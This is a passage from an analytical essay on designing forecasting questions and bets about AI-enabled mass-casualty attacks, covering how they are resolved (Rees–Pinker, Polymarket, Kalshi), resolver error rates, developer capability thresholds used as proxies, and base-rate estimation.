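Another improvement is to add a companion question that leaves out the AI clause but is otherwise identical. Suppose one forecaster gives the companion question 6% and the full question 1%, while another gives them 6% and 4%. They agree about how likely a large attack is but disagree about AI's part in it, since the first expects provable material help from AI in one such attack out of six and the second in two out of three. With only the full question, they would see 1% against 4% and might think they disagreed about how likely an attack is.

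## Who decides the outcome, and what happens when the evidence is disputed

Careful wording doesn't help if nobody can find out what happened, or if nobody with authority will say. When Martin Rees and Steven Pinker bet on whether there would be a biological disaster, they didn't specify how to establish its cause, so the bet stayed open for four years after it was due to be settled.

### Rees against Pinker

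Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, first wrote about the danger in 2002. On Long Bets, a website where the nonprofit Long Now Foundation registers public wagers, he predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". By "bioerror" he meant a mistake with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for a stake of $400, with the winnings promised to charity. Rees (2021) says in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article he wrote with Pinker, that he fervently hoped to lose.

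The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* sets the odds at evens, so the stakes show little about how likely either man thought a disaster was. Pinker's side was a good bet whether he put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%. The terms used the highest casualty figure from three health bodies, but they included no test for distinguishing an attack or an accident from a natural outbreak.

Covid-19 easily passed the bet's threshold of harm. The science writer Matt Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. The outcome then depended on the cause, because Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics and Pinker would not have taken it otherwise. When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped to people from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the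 two men immediately agreed by email that they could not dismiss a leak of an altered virus from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they postponed the decision until the evidence was clearer. By June they had written that they might never be able to settle the bet.

In 2022 Pinker and Rees agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that Covid-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, that they borrowed the criterion and the deadline from Metaculus to fix their "too-vague-to-settle bet". The list included the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and their counterparts in China, Germany, Japan and elsewhere. It also included Public Health England, which no longer existed when Ridley went through the names in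 December 2024. Ridley believes the leak happened, but he expected none of the agencies to take a side, mostly because of bureaucratic inertia.

He also asked both men what they thought had happened. Rees said the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker expected to win the bet but put the chance of a leak at 0.6. Both therefore thought a leak more likely than not, even though the bet's rule was about to favour Pinker, who had bet against one.

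Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved "no" on 2 January 2025, when the collective forecast of its 588 forecasters was a 1% chance of "yes". Under the rule both bettors had agreed to, Pinker had won. He had already conceded in his letter that winning would not resolve the scientific question.

Pinker's 0.6 and the forecasters' 1% are compatible because the bet had come to depend on whether two cautious public bodies would commit to a conclusion about the virus's origin within about three years, rather than on the origin itself. Someone certain of a leak could sensibly have given that 1% too.

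The choice of bodies mattered at least as much as the evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2023 the US Energy Department concluded, with low confidence, that a leak was the most likely origin, and the director of the FBI said his agency also favoured one. The same article described an animal origin as scientists' leading hypothesis. If the list had consisted of American security agencies, the same two-statement rule would have made Rees the winner that year. The CIA also came to favour a leak on 25 January 2025, less than four weeks after the deadline. ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025) notes that the agency had low confidence in this judgement and had reviewed only information it already held.

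Other Metaculus questions about the origin of Covid-19 show how hard it is to write a workable rule. *Will it turn out that Covid-19 originated inside a research lab* (2020) asked about the origin directly and drew 877 forecasters, but Metaculus declared the answer ambiguous in May 2021, which voided the question. *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) required only one official body to reach a conclusion. It also resolved as ambiguous, with the crowd at 37%. An agency can reach a conclusion with high or low confidence, and the title set no minimum. A stricter question, *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021), resolved no without trouble. Rules that count statements are easier to apply than rules about the truth, but a question can resolve cleanly under them without settling the original dispute.

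### Who can settle a bet

Most private bettors choose a person or a small panel to decide the outcome. On Long Bets, the two bettors decide if both are alive and agree, and otherwise the Long Now Foundation does. The writer Gwern knew of no complaints about misjudged outcomes as of 2017, though only about nine bets had finished. Paying for expert judges is impractical for a $400 bet but can make sense for a six-figure one. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes a debate on the origin of Covid-19 in which the two contestants each staked $100,000. They agreed on two judges, one with a background in immunology and the other in mathematical virology, and paid each $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Both judges decided for a natural origin.

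Agreeing on a judge is harder when the subject is political. When the outcome of a bet about terrorism in France was disputed, one party refused arbitration because he had yet to meet anyone neutral about radical Islam and terrorism. His opponent replied on Econlib that an arbiter only had to apply the literal terms in ordinary English. That is a good answer if the terms are about a number of deaths, but a poor one if they depend on whether a chatbot made an attack deadlier, since an arbiter has to judge that from incomplete evidence and will be influenced by existing opinions of chatbots.

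People who know enough to judge the outcome are also likely to work in the field. *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* is a Manifold market about language models and pandemic agents. Its author disclosed a job at SecureBio, where colleagues evaluate that risk. The author also promised to consult two named people and follow the majority if the outcome proved ambiguous, so traders at least knew who would decide.

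On a commercial platform, the staff may decide the outcome. In February 2026, Kalshi's market on who would perform at the Super Bowl reached $47.3 million in trading volume, and a similar one on Polymarket passed $10 million. Millions of people saw the rapper Cardi B appear briefly in the half-time show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone, but the two companies interpreted "perform" differently. Polymarket paid out on yes. Kalshi's staff found that their rules did not clearly cover the case, so they froze trading and settled at the last traded price, paying 26 cents per yes contract and 74 cents per no contract. The law firm Steptoe reports that one trader complained to the federal regulator and asked for about $3,700, and that the regulator distanced itself, noting that the platforms write their own rulebooks.

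Polymarket leaves its disputes to the holders of a crypto token called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, and the outcome stands if nobody challenges it in time. The first challenge restarts the process, and a second sends the question to a vote in which people with more tokens have more votes. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a market that reached a vote in December 2026, even though its rules named the data firm whose labels would identify the relevant wallets. Voting means that Polymarket doesn't have to judge disputes itself, but nothing in the design stops a large token holder from also betting heavily on the answer.

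In June 2026 that worry applied to a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran. The contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, but the two governments had announced only an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. The following month, two investors sued Polymarket over a market on whether Strategy, a company with a large reserve of bitcoin, would sell any. They say that Strategy disclosed a sale of 32 bitcoins in an official filing but the market still resolved to "no", according to *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (Haberler, 2026). *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for establishing the truth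 is open to manipulation. These are allegations, but the Strategy case is discouraging for misuse bets, which will rarely have evidence as plain as a company's own filing.

Bettors can also let later opinion decide. In 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* asked forecasters for their real beliefs and did not score the answers. A companion question scored them on how well they predicted the crowd's eventual consensus. The organisers admitted that people could game the two questions by misreporting their beliefs to move the consensus, and asked them not to. That request would not be enough if money were at stake. It is safer to poll people with no stake in the bet. The blogger Scott Alexander bet that new evidence over two years would not persuade superforecasters that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak, and kept the terms secret to avoid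 influencing the polls. He revealed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* in August 2026 that he had won $250,000.

### Two declarations or one admission

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about engineered outbreaks has the best settlement rule of the questions discussed so far. The initiative's staff look for a broad scientific consensus and require at least two declarations from listed sources. The sources need only find it "highly likely" that bioengineering caused the event. A credible admission by the responsible party, such as the laboratory that leaked the agent or the person who released it, is enough by itself. The rule excludes events from before the question opened and names Covid-19 specifically, so a later finding about that pandemic's origin cannot settle a question about 2029.

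Requiring two declarations protects the question against one careless or politically motivated agency, and accepting an admission allows the question to be settled when agencies stay quiet. "Highly likely" is a higher bar than the "more likely than not" in the Rees–Pinker rule. The Energy Department's low-confidence opinion would probably not have met the "highly likely" standard.

A question about AI could copy most of this, but the admission clause needs more work. Scientists can look for signs of engineering in a pathogen's genome, but nothing in a pathogen or the remains of a bomb shows that the attacker consulted a chatbot. An attacker's account would be weak evidence that AI made a difference. An admission by the AI's developer would be stronger evidence, because the developer can check the conversations, but people suing the company could use that admission against it.

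Developers sometimes publish embarrassing facts about their systems. OpenAI released details of its agents' hacking in August 2026, and Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot reported incidents of their own, as Astral Codex Ten noted. But those incidents killed nobody, and a company facing thousands of wrongful-death claims would probably disclose less.

### Evidence that few people can see

After an AI-enabled attack, bettors may have to wait for a company to release its records, as they waited for a foreign government to open its records on Covid-19. Chatbot developers hold the conversations, and the public sees them only if police release them, a party files them in open court or the company publishes them. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a home computer, the company has no log to release, and the attacker can destroy the record by wiping the disk.

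Criminal courts may not help much, because a prosecutor has to show that the accused planned or carried out the attack, and can do so without showing that a chatbot improved it. A judge may seal the relevant files to protect the trial, and a guilty plea can end the case before anyone presents them. Civil suits against a developer are more useful, since the plaintiffs have to argue that the AI made a difference. That is one reason so much detail has emerged about Tumbler Ridge. But if the parties settle, the court will make no finding for a resolver to cite.

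Intelligence agencies may know more than a court and have good reasons to withhold it, since a full account of how AI helped one attacker could instruct another. It is also hard to predict when they will announce a conclusion. The CIA changed its public position on the origin of Covid-19 five years after the outbreak without any new intelligence, so even a forecaster with access to all its files could not have predicted the date. Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, reports that Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's response to Covid-19, came to favour a lab leak as late as August 2026.

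If a rule requires public statements for a yes, the question resolves no when agencies say nothing, whether AI played no part, the proof is in a sealed file, or every agency thought it was another agency's job to comment. Health agencies had no duty to state the odds of a laboratory leak, and police forces have no duty to say whether a chatbot made a bombing deadlier.

### What settlement errors do to the probability

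A bettor therefore has to forecast the resolver as well as the event. Let *p* be the chance that an attack meeting the definition really happens. Let *s* be the chance that the resolver declares yes if it does, and *f* the chance that the resolver declares yes if it doesn't. Then:

P(yes declared) = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

With invented values of *p* = 1%, *s* = 60% and *f* = 0.5%, the event happens in 100 out of 10,000 such questions, and the resolver recognises it in 60 of them. In the other 9,900, the resolver wrongly declares yes about 50 times. About 110 questions, or 1.1%, resolve yes, and 45% of those answers are wrong.

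A false-yes rate of 0.5% is plausible because a resolver could wrongly conclude that AI helped with a real attack that killed a thousand people. If there is a 5% chance of a large attack in which AI gave no material help, and the resolver mistakenly credits AI in one such case out of ten, this error alone produces a rate of 0.5%. After a disaster, reporters and politicians will be looking for something to blame, and a loose summary like the database entry on Red Fort could mislead a resolver.

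With *s* and *f* held at the same values, the errors matter most when the event is rare:

| True chance of the event | Chance of a declared yes | Share of declared yeses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.56% | 89% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 45% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 7% |

If the chance of an AI-enabled attack is 1%, the probability of a declared yes is also about 1%, but only because missed attacks and false alarms happen to cancel out. If the chance of an attack is 0.1%, a declared yes is more than five times as likely as an attack, and if it is 10%, a declared yes is about a third less likely. Two people who put the chance of an attack at 0.1% and 1% should therefore give answers that differ only by a factor of two. Someone who thinks such attacks are impossible should still answer 0.5%, because a false alarm could produce a yes.

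A reader who knew both error rates could calculate the true chance as *p* = (*y* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*), where *y* is the forecast that the resolver will declare yes. A forecast of 3% would then imply a true chance of 4.2%, or 1.7% if *f* were 2% instead of 0.5%. Nobody has settled enough questions of this kind to measure *f*, so small forecasts can't support fine distinctions about the risk.

The formula also shows how much a second declaration helps. Suppose a single agency recognises a real case 80% of the time and wrongly blames AI 5% of the time. If one declaration is enough and *p* is 1%, 86% of the yes answers are wrong. If the rule requires two agencies and they err independently, *s* falls to 64%, but *f* falls to 0.25%, and the share of yes answers that are wrong falls to 28%. Real agencies are not independent, because they read each other's reports, and after an AI-enabled attack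 they might all rely on one company's reading of its own logs. If they always agree, the second declaration adds nothing, so a rule should count two statements based on the same analysis as one.

### Waiting longer, voiding and splitting

Waiting longer for evidence should catch more real cases, and the redrafted question already allows two years after its window closes. But waiting also ties up bettors' money. Someone who buys a "no" contract at 97 cents gains 3 cents if the contract wins, which is about 1% a year if the money comes back after three years and 0.6% if it comes back after five. Gwern calculated this cost for Long Bets, assuming that the foundation's fund earns 3% a year and the stock market 7%. On those assumptions, a bettor who is certain to win at even odds still does worse than the market if the bet lasts more than about 18 years.

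A wait with no deadline is worse. Another Manifold market, *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?*, will resolve only when the answer is about 98% certain, which may take many years. In 2025 a commenter advertised a rival market as one "that will actually resolve".

Waiting may also achieve less than people expect. Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that he won by betting at least as much on a general pattern as on the case for a natural origin. He thought that decisive evidence about a controversial event rarely comes out between four and six years afterwards, and that people rarely change their minds without it. Rees and Pinker's four extra years fit the pattern. Chat logs may come out faster than laboratory records, because courts can order a company to produce them, so waiting two years seems worthwhile but waiting ten probably doesn't.

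A void clause returns the stakes when the evidence is unclear. This is fairer to someone who bet on an attack that happened but left no proof, but it barely improves the forecast. With the invented values above, the resolver misses a real attack in 0.4% of questions. If all of those became void, the share of the remaining questions that resolved yes would rise from 1.095% to 1.099%. Void clauses also leave the hardest questions without an answer, as happened to the 877 people who forecast the origin of Covid-19, and they let a nervous resolver avoid a difficult decision.

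A narrow clause for voiding a bet does less damage than a broad one. In *Bet with Zvi about Omicron*, Holden Karnofsky describes his bet with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on whether most of America's Covid-19 cases over 14 months would come in the first two. The bet would be void only if cases from a new strain changed the winner from Mowshowitz to Karnofsky. Either man could also appeal to a third party they had chosen in advance. A bet on AI misuse could similarly return the stakes only if the answer depends on a fact that a court has sealed.

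If the dispute is about a number, bettors can agree on a formula beforehand. The economist Robin Hanson made 11 bets, at ten to one, that Covid-19 would kill ten million people by 2022. The official count was 5.4 million, and a leading estimate of the true toll was 18.6 million. Many of the bets specified that if there were two figures, their geometric mean would be used. That mean was 10.02 million, so Hanson had won by 0.2%. Overcoming Bias' *My 11 Bets at 10-1 Odds On 10M Covid deaths by 2022* lists two opponents who claimed to have won, in bets worth $10,000 and $200. The 95% range for the estimated true toll went as low as 11.6 million, which would have made the mean 7.9 million, so the uncertainty in the data was far larger than Hanson's margin.

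The last remedy is to grade the outcome. A panel states the probability that AI gave material help, and a yes contract pays that fraction of a dollar. If the panel's probabilities are accurate on average, the average payout equals the true frequency of the event, and the bias in the table disappears. On Pinker's own estimate, Rees's charity would have received 60% of the pot. However, bettors would have reason to dispute every percentage point, and they would have to trust the panel's judgement far more than they would have to trust someone counting declarations. The Long Now Foundation forbids partial wins because it thinks a plain win or loss forces people to write clear terms. Kalshi's split over Cardi B had a further flaw because it based the payout on the last market price, which partly reflected traders' guesses about how Kalshi would rule.

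For the question about 1,000 deaths, the two-declaration rule with a limited wait looks like the best compromise:

A panel of three people decides by majority vote. The bettors name the panel before the question opens, and its members may not bet on the question or work for an AI developer. If no attack in the window has killed 1,000 people by the end of the twelve-month count, the panel immediately resolves the question as no. If one has, the question resolves as yes once two public bodies have each stated that an AI system more likely than not gave material help as defined above. Courts, official inquiries, police forces, intelligence services and government AI institutes qualify. Statements that rest on the same analysis count as one. An admission by the system's developer is also enough on its own if the developer publishes the relevant logs or shows them to the panel. An attacker's claim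 is not enough. If neither condition is met by 31 December 2031, the question resolves as no.

The long wait now applies only after a large attack, so in most cases bettors get their money back a year earlier. The clause that lets a company show its logs to the panel means it can help settle the question without publishing anything dangerous. A police statement that "the suspect used ChatGPT" would not count, because it establishes use, not material help. That strictness lowers *f* and also lowers *s*, perhaps by a lot, since officials seldom phrase their findings to suit a bet. The panel could therefore publish its own probability alongside the official answer. Bets would be paid according to the declarations, and anyone scoring the forecasts could use the panel's probability instead.

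## Questions about warning signs in place of attacks

The redrafted question about 1,000 deaths will probably resolve no, whether the true chance of such an attack is 0.1% or 5%. If an attack does happen, the question could take until the end of 2031 to resolve. Forecasters who want to learn something sooner use proxy questions about earlier signs of danger. These signs appear often. OpenAI publishes its findings on dangerous capabilities with each major model, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six releases in less than a year that came with such findings.

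### Declarations, official statements and trials

Most proxy questions about misuse depend on one of three things, most commonly a developer's declaration that its model has reached a capability threshold. In *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would report, by December 31st 2025, any system with "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A pre-mitigation score rates a model before its developer adds safeguards.

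Other questions can be settled by a statement from an official body. Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation for high-school educated* resolves yes if one of several named bodies explicitly says AI has "materially lowered barriers" to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for "non-expert individuals". It has traded at 70%, on very little play money, with a deadline at the end of 2029. Such a statement is one of five ways the question can resolve yes. Another is a new regulation that cites the risk as its justification, so worried legislators could settle the question without any new evidence. The term "non-expert" could also cover a biology graduate, although the title specifies people with a high-school education.

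An official statement may also depend on what a company has said. One of the named bodies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI and Anthropic helped found. Another is the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by governments and written by independent scientists. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes an update to the report, and its evidence of models' growing knowledge of such weapons includes the extra safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen to apply. Someone who counted the companies' declarations and the report as separate warnings would count some of the same evidence twice.

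A controlled study is more independent, as long as the question specifies how large an effect the study must find. The Manifold market on language models and pandemic agents, whose author worked at SecureBio, required people with a language model to get "far easier access to pandemic agents than non-LLM participants". Access meant a plan that experts judged workable, not possession of an agent. The market would resolve no if a new study found little change from two studies in early 2024, neither of which had found a statistically significant effect. The rules did not cover a study that found moderately easier access.

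One trader suggested that any statistically significant advantage should be enough, and pointed to OpenAI's tests of its model o1-preview, whose answers were more accurate than human experts' in 72% of comparisons. But a statistically significant advantage can be small. The tests also compared the model with experts, which doesn't show how much better a person does with the model's help.

A clearer question would specify a ratio between the success rates with and without AI, such as two to one, and a minimum number of participants. If 6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The Active Site laboratory trial had 153 people in total. Without a minimum size, a question can resolve "no" because the study was too small to detect a real effect.

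### OpenAI's "High" score

The Metaculus question came from a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey had 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Their median probability for a High score was 30%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On Metaculus, the probability was 25% when eight people had forecast, 40% when nine had, and 10% at another point.

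Respondents were forecasting a score on the four-level scale, from Low to Critical, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). A model was High on CBRN if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a CBRN threat. Epoch AI found that many respondents doubted that a model would come up with anything truly novel or give non-experts much help. Some may also have thought that OpenAI would be reluctant to report a high score.

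In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats. On 15 April its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the scale, dropping the Low and Medium levels and moving nuclear and radiological weapons out of the main categories, which left "Biological and Chemical". The scorecard, which had listed the pre-mitigation scores, became a "Capabilities Report". High now meant that a model gave novices enough help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 allowed, to create known biological or chemical threats. The clause about experts and new threats remained only at the Critical level, and only for highly dangerous new threats.

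The survey's organisers, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* on 8 May that the question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked CBRN risks differently. Two other questions, on hacking and on models acting autonomously, had already resolved yes under the old scale.

In June, OpenAI warned that its coming models would carry a higher risk of helping people develop biological weapons (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*). On 17 July it released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in the biological and chemical category (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). It defined High as the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm, and wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It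 reasoned that recent improvements had each looked minor but could together carry a model over the threshold. OpenAI used almost the same wording to classify GPT-5 the following month.

The survey's final answer was yes. Eli Lifland, who had co-written the announcement in May, was in charge of resolution decisions, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI wrote that a later model, GPT-5.2, seemed to have met the 2023 test of meaningful help to non-experts, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made about ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. The companion question about persuasion stayed void because OpenAI had removed that category.

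Yes is a defensible answer because a model that enables novices to create known biological threats would also have met the 2023 definition, so the new High is, if anything, harder to reach than the old one. But a strict resolver could have said no, since OpenAI had reported no finding and no pre-mitigation score, and a cautious one could have kept to the decision, announced in May, to void the question. On the same facts about the model, the median forecast of 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49 (very poor) if the answer is yes, 0.09 (fairly good) if it is no, and no score if the question is void.

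### Precaution or finding

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months before OpenAI. Its policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which are meant to prevent people from stealing a model or using it to build CBRN weapons. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model's abilities required them. Under its policy, a model needs the stricter safeguards if it reaches a threshold, or if Anthropic hasn't established that it is far enough below one. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

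A Manifold question depended on Anthropic's first clear disclosure that it had trained a model and "found it to qualify for ASL-3". A trader posted Anthropic's announcement of a precautionary decision and asked whether it settled the question. The question's creator called this "a bit dicey, but I think not yet", and decided to wait until Anthropic claimed to have passed its CBRN threshold. The resolver of another question accepted a precautionary decision by OpenAI. Both resolvers had reasons, but anyone who compared their answers would wrongly infer that OpenAI's model had crossed a line that Anthropic's had not.

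A few words in the question would have prevented this. The table applies four possible wordings to the two announcements.

| What the developer must do | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the safeguards that its policy attaches to the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| State that the model may have reached the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| State that the model has reached the threshold | No | No |
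| Publish a pre-mitigation score of High | No; Anthropic used another scale | No; OpenAI had abolished the score |

The first wording suits someone who wants to know when companies become worried enough to spend money on safeguards. It should include a rule that the answer stands even if the company later withdraws the safeguards. The third is better for someone who wants to know what models can do, but it may stay unresolved for years, because a company that already applies the safeguards has little reason to announce that they were needed.

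Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* asks whether an AI will be able to supply all the missing knowledge by the end of 2026, and it has traded at 64%. One trader doubted that a laboratory would announce such a result, and expected at most a vague remark about a "concerning and extensive capacity" to help. The creator replied that such a remark would be too vague, but that a report of rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge would probably be enough. The creator thought this standard roughly equivalent to ASL-3 or to OpenAI's High.

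In 2025 both companies applied those labels without reporting that either threshold had been crossed. The market should resolve yes under the creator's rough equivalence, but not under the standard of rigorous experiments. The creator had tied the question to the labels, assuming that a company would apply them only after proving that a threshold had been crossed.

### When the company rewrites the scale

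OpenAI rewrote its scale 16 months after publishing it, and Anthropic has rewritten its own more often. The policy changes logged in Anthropic (2026) include a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes in March 2025, a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 and a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for these weapons. The first covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage, and for it Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The second covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it by replacing expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people in the world have. Anthropic judges this against a world with only the best AI models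 of 2023, whereas OpenAI's 2025 definition of High compares a model with the tools of 2021. If a question asks only for "uplift", the resolver has to choose between such baselines.

In the same policy, Anthropic asks developers to argue that their models are safe, and no longer sorts its recommendations by AI Safety Level. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This leaves forecasters with no test result to predict, though it may be an honest account of the science.

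Open questions still use the old labels. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) asks about "CBRN risk level 4", and three forecasters put the date in October 2027. If Anthropic announces that a model has reached the threshold for novel weapons, whoever settles the question will have to decide whether that counts as level 4. The question stays open until 2036, so the labels could change again before it closes.

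Writing a new question for the new scale doesn't solve this either. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025) opened on 1 July 2025 and used OpenAI's revised category. Its one forecaster expected High in April 2026 and Critical in August 2027. Sixteen days after the question opened, OpenAI announced that it would treat ChatGPT Agent as High. The forecast was nine months too late if that announcement counts, but the announcement didn't settle the question if it requires a finding that the system reached High.

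Question writers can also freeze the definitions. Another Manifold question uses OpenAI's thresholds as they stood on 19 December 2023, so OpenAI can't change the question's meaning by revising them. The question's author resolves it when 90% confident that a model has met one of the thresholds, but has to judge this without seeing OpenAI's unpublished tests, so traders also have to predict the author's opinion.

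Manifold's *AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* relies on the developers' own reports, or on independent ones if people believe the developers' are untrustworthy. Traders gave 57% for January 2026 and 75% for January 2027. The rules don't say who decides whether a developer is untrustworthy, or on what grounds. The full question also counts sophisticated cyberattacks, although the title mentions only CBRN, so a model that is good at hacking could settle it as yes even if it posed no biological risk.

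A fallback clause would have dealt with most of these cases. It could say that the definitions in force when the question opened apply throughout, and that a declaration on a new scale counts if a model that met the new definition would also have met the old one. A named resolver would make that comparison, and the question would be void only if the company stopped reporting on the category. With this clause, OpenAI's rewrite in April would not have made the "High" question ambiguous, although the question's author would still have had to say whether a precautionary decision counted.

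### From a warning sign to the risk of an attack

A proxy question can resolve correctly and still be weak evidence about attacks. A pre-mitigation score describes a model that the public can't use. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High, it also trained the system to refuse dangerous requests and set up expert review of suspicious ones, Fortune (2025) reported. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts lowered their risk forecasts almost to the baseline once they assumed safeguards on models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

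Hands-on skill matters as well. Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT Agent that did not refuse requests. OpenAI reports that they thought it would substantially benefit graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement. The model also made errors that could have set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts thought the real threat was an ingenious novice who was willing to persist. An attack also needs someone who wants to carry it out, which no test of a model can measure.

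These objections show that a yes on the proxy is weak evidence of a coming attack, but weak evidence is still useful if forecasters say in advance how far it would move them. Their numbers have to be consistent. If *A* is an attack and *Y* is a yes on the proxy question, then:

P(*A*) = P(*A* | *Y*)·P(*Y*) + P(*A* | not *Y*)·(1 − P(*Y*))

It follows that P(*A* | *Y*) can't be more than P(*A*) ÷ P(*Y*), so a yes that forecasters strongly expected can raise their estimate of an attack only slightly. Someone who gives the proxy a 70% chance, as traders did for the question about official statements, can multiply their estimate by at most 1.4 after a yes. At 30%, the limit is 3.3.

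The size of the change depends on how much more likely a yes is if the danger is real than if it isn't. In this invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that current models give novices real help toward a biological attack. She puts the yearly risk of an attack at 0.7% if they do and 0.2% if they don't, for an overall risk of 0.3%. She sees a 90% chance that a developer will apply its strictest safeguards if the help is real, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because a careful company would act before it was sure. She sees a 60% chance that a large controlled trial will find a doubling of success if the help is real, and a 10% chance if it isn't.

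| Proxy | Chance of a yes | Yearly risk after a yes | Yearly risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer applies its strictest safeguards | 66% | 0.34% | 0.23% |
| Large trial finds a doubling of success | 20% | 0.50% | 0.25% |

The developer's decision barely changes her estimate, since she expected it in either case. She would have learned more if the developer had investigated thoroughly and decided that the safeguards weren't needed. The trial is less likely to produce a yes, but a yes would raise her estimate by two thirds. The calculation leaves out the effect of the safeguards, which could bring the risk after the developer's decision below 0.3%.

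Two people who disagree about attacks can each fill in the last two columns before they bet on a proxy. If the sceptic writes the same number in both, the bet will show who understands AI companies better but won't help resolve the disagreement about attacks. They should then look for a proxy that tests the sceptic's reason for doubting that attacks will happen. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main doubt is about tacit knowledge, so a company's announcement that it is taking precautions gives her little reason to change her mind. A trial in which novices with AI succeeded at the laboratory work much more often than novices without it would be directly relevant to that doubt.

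## Building a probability from base rates and separate steps

The yearly risks of 0.2% and 0.7% in the last example were invented. A real forecaster has to estimate such risks without a precedent, because no terrorist has ever started an epidemic that killed thousands of people. One approach is to estimate the risk from how long the world has gone without such an event. The other is to split the event into steps that each have some evidence of their own, estimate the probability of each step separately, and multiply the probabilities.

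### Counting from the record

Terrorist attacks using biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the anthrax letters of 2001, according to *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* by Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI. That averages 0.18 deaths a year, which would be a very poor estimate of the expected toll if a single rare attack could kill a million people.

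The count for the rare attack itself is zero, so dividing it by the number of years gives a yearly probability of zero, and nobody should bet at those odds. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids this problem. It starts by treating every yearly probability *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then weights each one by (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of *n* years in a row without an attack. The weighted average is 1/(*n* + 2), so fifty years without an attack give 1/52, or about 1.9% a year.

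This figure depends heavily on when the count starts. A forecaster who counts from 1900 to 2025 has 126 years without a catastrophe and gets 0.8%. One who considers only the era of synthetic biology relevant, which Righetti dates to roughly the last 20 years, gets 4.5%. The rule gives the same 1.9% for a terrorist epidemic that kills 10,000 people as for one that kills 10 million, because neither has happened. The answer also depends largely on the starting assumption, which implies a 50% chance of a catastrophe in the first year. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1 and cuts the answer from 1.9% to 1.0%.

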